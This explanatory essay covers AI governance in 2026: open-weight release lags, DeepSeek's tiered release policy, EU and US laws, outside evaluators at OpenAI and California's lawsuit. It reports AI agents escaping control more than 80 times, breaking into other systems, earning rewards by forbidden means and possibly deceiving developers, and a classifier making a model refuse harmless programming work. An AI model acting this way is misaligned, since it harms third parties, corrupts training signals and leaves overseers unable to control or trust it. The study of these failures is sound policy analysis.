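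Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A three-month lag would have given defenders until July to repair the flaws that such a model can find, and a one-year lag would give them until April 2027. Either is useful to a large software company, but a hospital that runs old equipment may need longer. Average lags can mislead, because a published model may match its rivals on popular benchmarks and still be much worse at hacking or biology. Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weakened offensive hacking skills, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Users might be able to restore those skills with more training, but that takes more effort than removing a model's refusals.

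### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights can accept most of this and still think that publishing them is usually right. Researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, including whether it recognises when it is being tested, and few of them work for the companies that own the best models. Publication also lets anyone check a company's safety claims, which the public otherwise mostly has to take on trust.

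Competition matters too, because if only a few companies control the most capable systems, they can set prices and decide who gets access. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models unavoidable in global competition. Exame (2026) points out that companies value the freedom to run these models on their own computers and adapt them.

Defenders may have the most to gain from published models. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending private data to anyone. A hosted service may refuse the same work because its classifiers can't easily tell a defender from an attacker. Anthropic's extra classifier on Fable 5, for example, made the model more likely to stop harmless programming work. If attackers will get a capable model anyway, denying one to ordinary defenders makes things worse.

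This argument is strong for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and fix it. It is weaker for biology, because wide access to a model does not give the public a vaccine. It also works best for models that add little to what attackers already have, which is probably true of nearly all the models published so far. In December 2025, Transformer criticised DeepSeek for reporting no safety tests of its new V3.2 model, but added that the model was unlikely to be dangerous and that there were few concrete examples of anyone using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm.

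The lack of examples is weak evidence, though, because the developer will probably never find out when someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reputation on open weights. In an earlier explanation of its models, DeepSeek promised to publish all of their weights, and in July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. On 3 December the company published a policy that makes releasing weights conditional.

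The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will judge a model separately in each of these areas, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, so a model with modest overall scores can still face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises the levels as follows:

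| Level | Ability compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval, and tests without safeguards. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
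| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show and document a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

Permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website does not cover publishing it. If the company can't show the required margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. An ethics committee of at least seven people, possibly including outside experts, will oversee the policy, and Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review the policy at least once a year. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and it has not said it will withhold any particular model.

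Testing without safeguards is right for a model that anyone will be able to download, and the policy assigns the burden of proof correctly for the most capable models.

The weakness is that the levels depend on what other developers have done. DeepSeek may publish any model weaker than the strongest one already available, which makes sense if the strongest one is harmless. But if a careless rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could then publish slightly weaker ones at the lowest level. Similarly, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would drop from L3 to L2 once the best closed models had moved further ahead, although it would be no less dangerous. DeepSeek would still have to analyse it against the red lines, but Actualno reports that these rest mainly on expert judgement, and DeepSeek keeps the record of its safety margin private.

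Even so, the policy is a considerable change in an industry that has published little about safety. Actualno cites a count by the research company SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The share actually tested must be higher, because companies don't publish all their tests. For example, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had run such tests privately.

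### How close misuse has come

The evidence shows that AI already lets less skilled people do more damage with cyberattacks, and that it does much of the work in some serious operations. An AI-assisted attack that costs billions of dollars would not be surprising. A catastrophe would require an attacker who wants destruction more than money and can cause physical damage that outlasts the attack, and no known case comes close to that.

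Biological attacks could cause far more deaths, but there is much less evidence that AI has made them easier. The only large trial found that AI did not clearly help novices complete the full sequence of steps, and the most worrying judgement about trained people comes from a company assessing its own product. The evidence does not show that a released model could enable a pandemic today, but nobody has ruled it out for the best models of 2026. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the weights of such models private, because a company can still publish them later.

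A trial in which trained biologists use a 2026 model on harmless tasks, with its safeguards off, would reduce the uncertainty more than another threat report. There may be little time to run it. If published models are three months to a year behind, one as capable as Mythos 5 should appear by June 2027, unless its developer holds it back.

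## Whether laws, auditors and courts can enforce caution

Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to hold back a dangerous model. Several companies have weakened their promises to pause, so outside checks matter most when a company would rather skip expensive precautions. By late 2026 governments had begun to penalize carelessness, but hardly anyone outside the companies had the power to block a launch in advance.

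| Measure | Who is covered | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training calculations | Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks | Report serious incidents and keep reducing risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No advance approval, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
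| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| California's SB 813 (from January 2027) | Developers who choose to have an audit | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | None for refusing an audit | None |
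| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers who volunteer | Let the government examine the model for up to 30 days | Nothing compulsory | None | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and outside assessment | The same | None | None |

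### Duties to test and duties to publish

The EU AI Act imposes the heaviest obligations. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the dangers it poses across the Union, and to protect it against theft. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures would work much better on a model offered as an online service than on one whose weights have been published.

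The Act is weaker on internal deployment. Its recitals exempt a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model used only for its developer's research could fit that description for months.

SB 53 relies more on publicity, but it covers more of what happens inside the company. As National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. The law also penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, making a voluntary promise a legal duty. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change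 and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could legally delete a promise to pause that it found inconvenient.

Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only that exception might have required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could argue about whether it applied. A law meant to prevent catastrophes would be more useful if it clearly covered near misses.

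The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain each kind of redaction and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers knew that publicity had limits, and wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

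The fines give companies little extra reason to be cautious. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The largest European fine would be big enough for the same company's board to notice, at $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

New York's law resembles California's. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, agreed with the governor, leaves out that ban.

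According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), an earlier California bill contained a section on outside audits, but the governor vetoed it after objections from the technology industry, and SB 53 left the audits out. California brought them back in voluntary form in September 2026 with SB 813, under which the state will give official credentials to independent organisations that assess AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that developers don't need an audit to do business in California, but an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029 and bars them from checking their own earlier work.

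Voluntary audits offer the most to careful companies, and careless ones can decline them. If a good report also lowers liability, a company benefits more from a lenient auditor than from a strict one. The independence rules help, but they would help more if the state assigned the auditors. California may still make the system stricter. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies. In November the state recommended new safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency responses (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

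### What the US government can do

The federal government tests many frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing by CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with few or no safeguards, which makes the results more informative. But *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the government disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor what it would do about a bad result.

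In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a second voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Section 3(c) rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

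An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI. The shorter period could matter because testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work.

Ten days after ruling out compulsory licences, the US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of those powers for such a purpose. The order came three days after the launch, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

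The US government can stop a model in an emergency, but it has no settled procedure for doing so. It published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and according to Anthropic's evidence, the gap in the safeguards gave attackers almost nothing new. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to defend software. If the government uses its power this way, it could block a fairly safe model and miss a dangerous one.

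The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. The companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

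A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a company tells the public that outsiders check its safeguards and they don't, a state can sue it for misleading people.

### What outside evaluators may see at OpenAI

The outside auditor is the most promising part of the accord, because an auditor working inside a company can notice things that no company would put in a report. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops (L.A. Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman called this a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same" (The Indian Express,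 *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give four organisations narrower tasks, which Zvi describes from the companies' announcements:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
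- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of the reinforcement learning kind. A broader study of the company's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

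The assessors can see a good deal, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they can't publish all of it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which may be the most dangerous ones.

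Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR asked to investigate internal incidents and to survey misalignment broadly, but OpenAI agreed only to something smaller.

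Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary at all, given Altman's pledge. OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, so they have a grievance as well as inside knowledge. But their main factual claim is easy to check against the published terms, and it seems right. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that they support its commitments under the accord.

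The failures before the Hugging Face attack show how the difference in access could matter. By studying a training run, METR might catch a model earning rewards by forbidden means, as happened that summer. But staff also received an alert in June and decided to let the test continue. An evaluator who could read the discussion of that alert might have objected at the time, while one limited to an agreed set of records would probably have learned about it afterwards. Even an evaluator with the fuller access could only have objected, because none of the four can stop a training run or a launch.

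### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI signed these agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the same break-in. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, in effect accusing the company of carelessness before any public launch (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026).

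According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it developed its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

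The complaint's best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If prosecutors use a company's own reports against it, other companies may put less effort into finding their own failures. SB 53's reporting duties reduce that problem slightly, since hiding a serious incident is itself a violation.

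OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. His complaint about unequal treatment is fair, since several other companies' models also broke into systems in 2026. But it is a poor defence against the charge of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless.

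No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November, and OpenAI has not had a chance to test the evidence at a trial.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for them. If it counted a misleading statement once for every person who relied on it, the total for a million people would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

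Court orders could matter more than fines or damages. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could order this without waiting for a catastrophe, and could punish the company for disobeying. But a trial may take years, and the models and the necessary safeguards will have changed by then.

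State officials may have a quicker route in OpenAI's case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critics' report on the company's restructuring, argues that attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision, and that the non-profit which controls those decisions must answer for how it handled the attack. No other developer has made such commitments, so this route would not be a model for the industry.

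### Why damages afterwards deter weakly

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount it can pay. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe and *A* everything the company owns. A precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of the catastrophe by *d*. Society gains *dH* from the precaution on average. The company saves only *dA* in damages if *A* is smaller than *H*, so looking only at its own costs, it will skip the precaution whenever

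*dA* < *c* < *dH*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the company owns $100 billion, and a $3 billion precaution would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would be worth $10 billion to society but would save the company only $1 billion, because the company can't lose more than it owns. If victims could prove their case only half the time, it would save the company $500 million. Executives who care about other people's lives may pay for the precaution anyway, but the law would not give them enough reason to.

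Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would inspect companies and charge careless ones more. But insurers can go bankrupt, and they would struggle to set premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

Another approach is to charge companies heavily for near misses, which they survive and can pay for. In the example, $900 billion of the damage would go unpaid. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $9 billion for each near miss would cover that amount. But nobody knows the ratio. If it were 10,000 to one, the right charge would be $90 million, and a $9 billion charge would punish developers far too severely for small failures.

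Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can prevent it only by making companies more careful about smaller harms with the same causes. For the largest risks, rules that apply before the harm have a clear advantage over compensation afterwards.

### The objections to regulation

A better model can help researchers cure diseases and help hospitals repair their software, and each month of delay postpones those benefits. The Fable 5 order shows how a badly aimed intervention can postpone them for very little gain in safety. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* favours standard tests but argues that the market should develop them, and warns that compulsory government tests would put American developers at a disadvantage.

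The same article warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals and developers who publish their weights. SB 53 reduces this danger slightly, because only companies with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risk. Its other main duties apply to every frontier developer, however small. The large companies' motives deserve some suspicion. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something". A self-interested proposal can still be good, but outsiders should write the details.

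Governments can also become dependent on the industry they regulate. The L.A. Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California still sued one of the two companies, which is some evidence of independence.

Competition from abroad is the hardest objection to answer. If American rules slowed only American developers, a less careful foreign company could take the lead, and the world might end up less safe. This objection applies most strongly to long delays and much less to requirements for secure test environments or honest incident reports, which a company can meet without losing its lead. A review that applied to all American developers would also leave their ranking relative to one another unchanged. The European rules apply to any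 developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a large market can regulate foreign companies without their governments' consent.

The federal government has so far given more weight to these objections than to the danger. In December 2025 Trump signed an order discouraging state laws on AI, and in September 2026 he dismissed Amodei's concerns, saying "whoever wins with AI wins". But The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the November elections and public worry about AI have made a federal safety law more likely.

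### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for such a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. The law would apply before a model reached customers and would fill the largest gap in existing American laws.

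Amodei also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. If each generation takes 120 days to produce the next, a year allows about three generations, and adding a 90-day wait to each would reduce this to fewer than two. The actual effect would be smaller, because developers would surely keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The wait would be useful mainly if evaluators spent it looking for problems and could extend it when they found one.

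Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level. According to InfoCom, their essay leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI has published its models' scores on the measure it prefers, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Companies could easily evade the limits if each measured its own models.

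Agreements between rivals may also break competition law. Amodei has asked for government support and exemptions so that developers can coordinate, while Altman argued in September that they could begin without either. Both are partly right, because companies can share safety methods and give evaluators access now, but competition law exists to prevent private agreements to limit output or delay products, even when made for good reasons.

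Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider all of this too weak and have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge each model's safety, but they would still need a way to recognise a forbidden system before somebody finished building it.

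Any national limit would eventually need foreign cooperation. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be hardest. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was complying, and research inside a company's own data centre is much easier to hide than a public launch.
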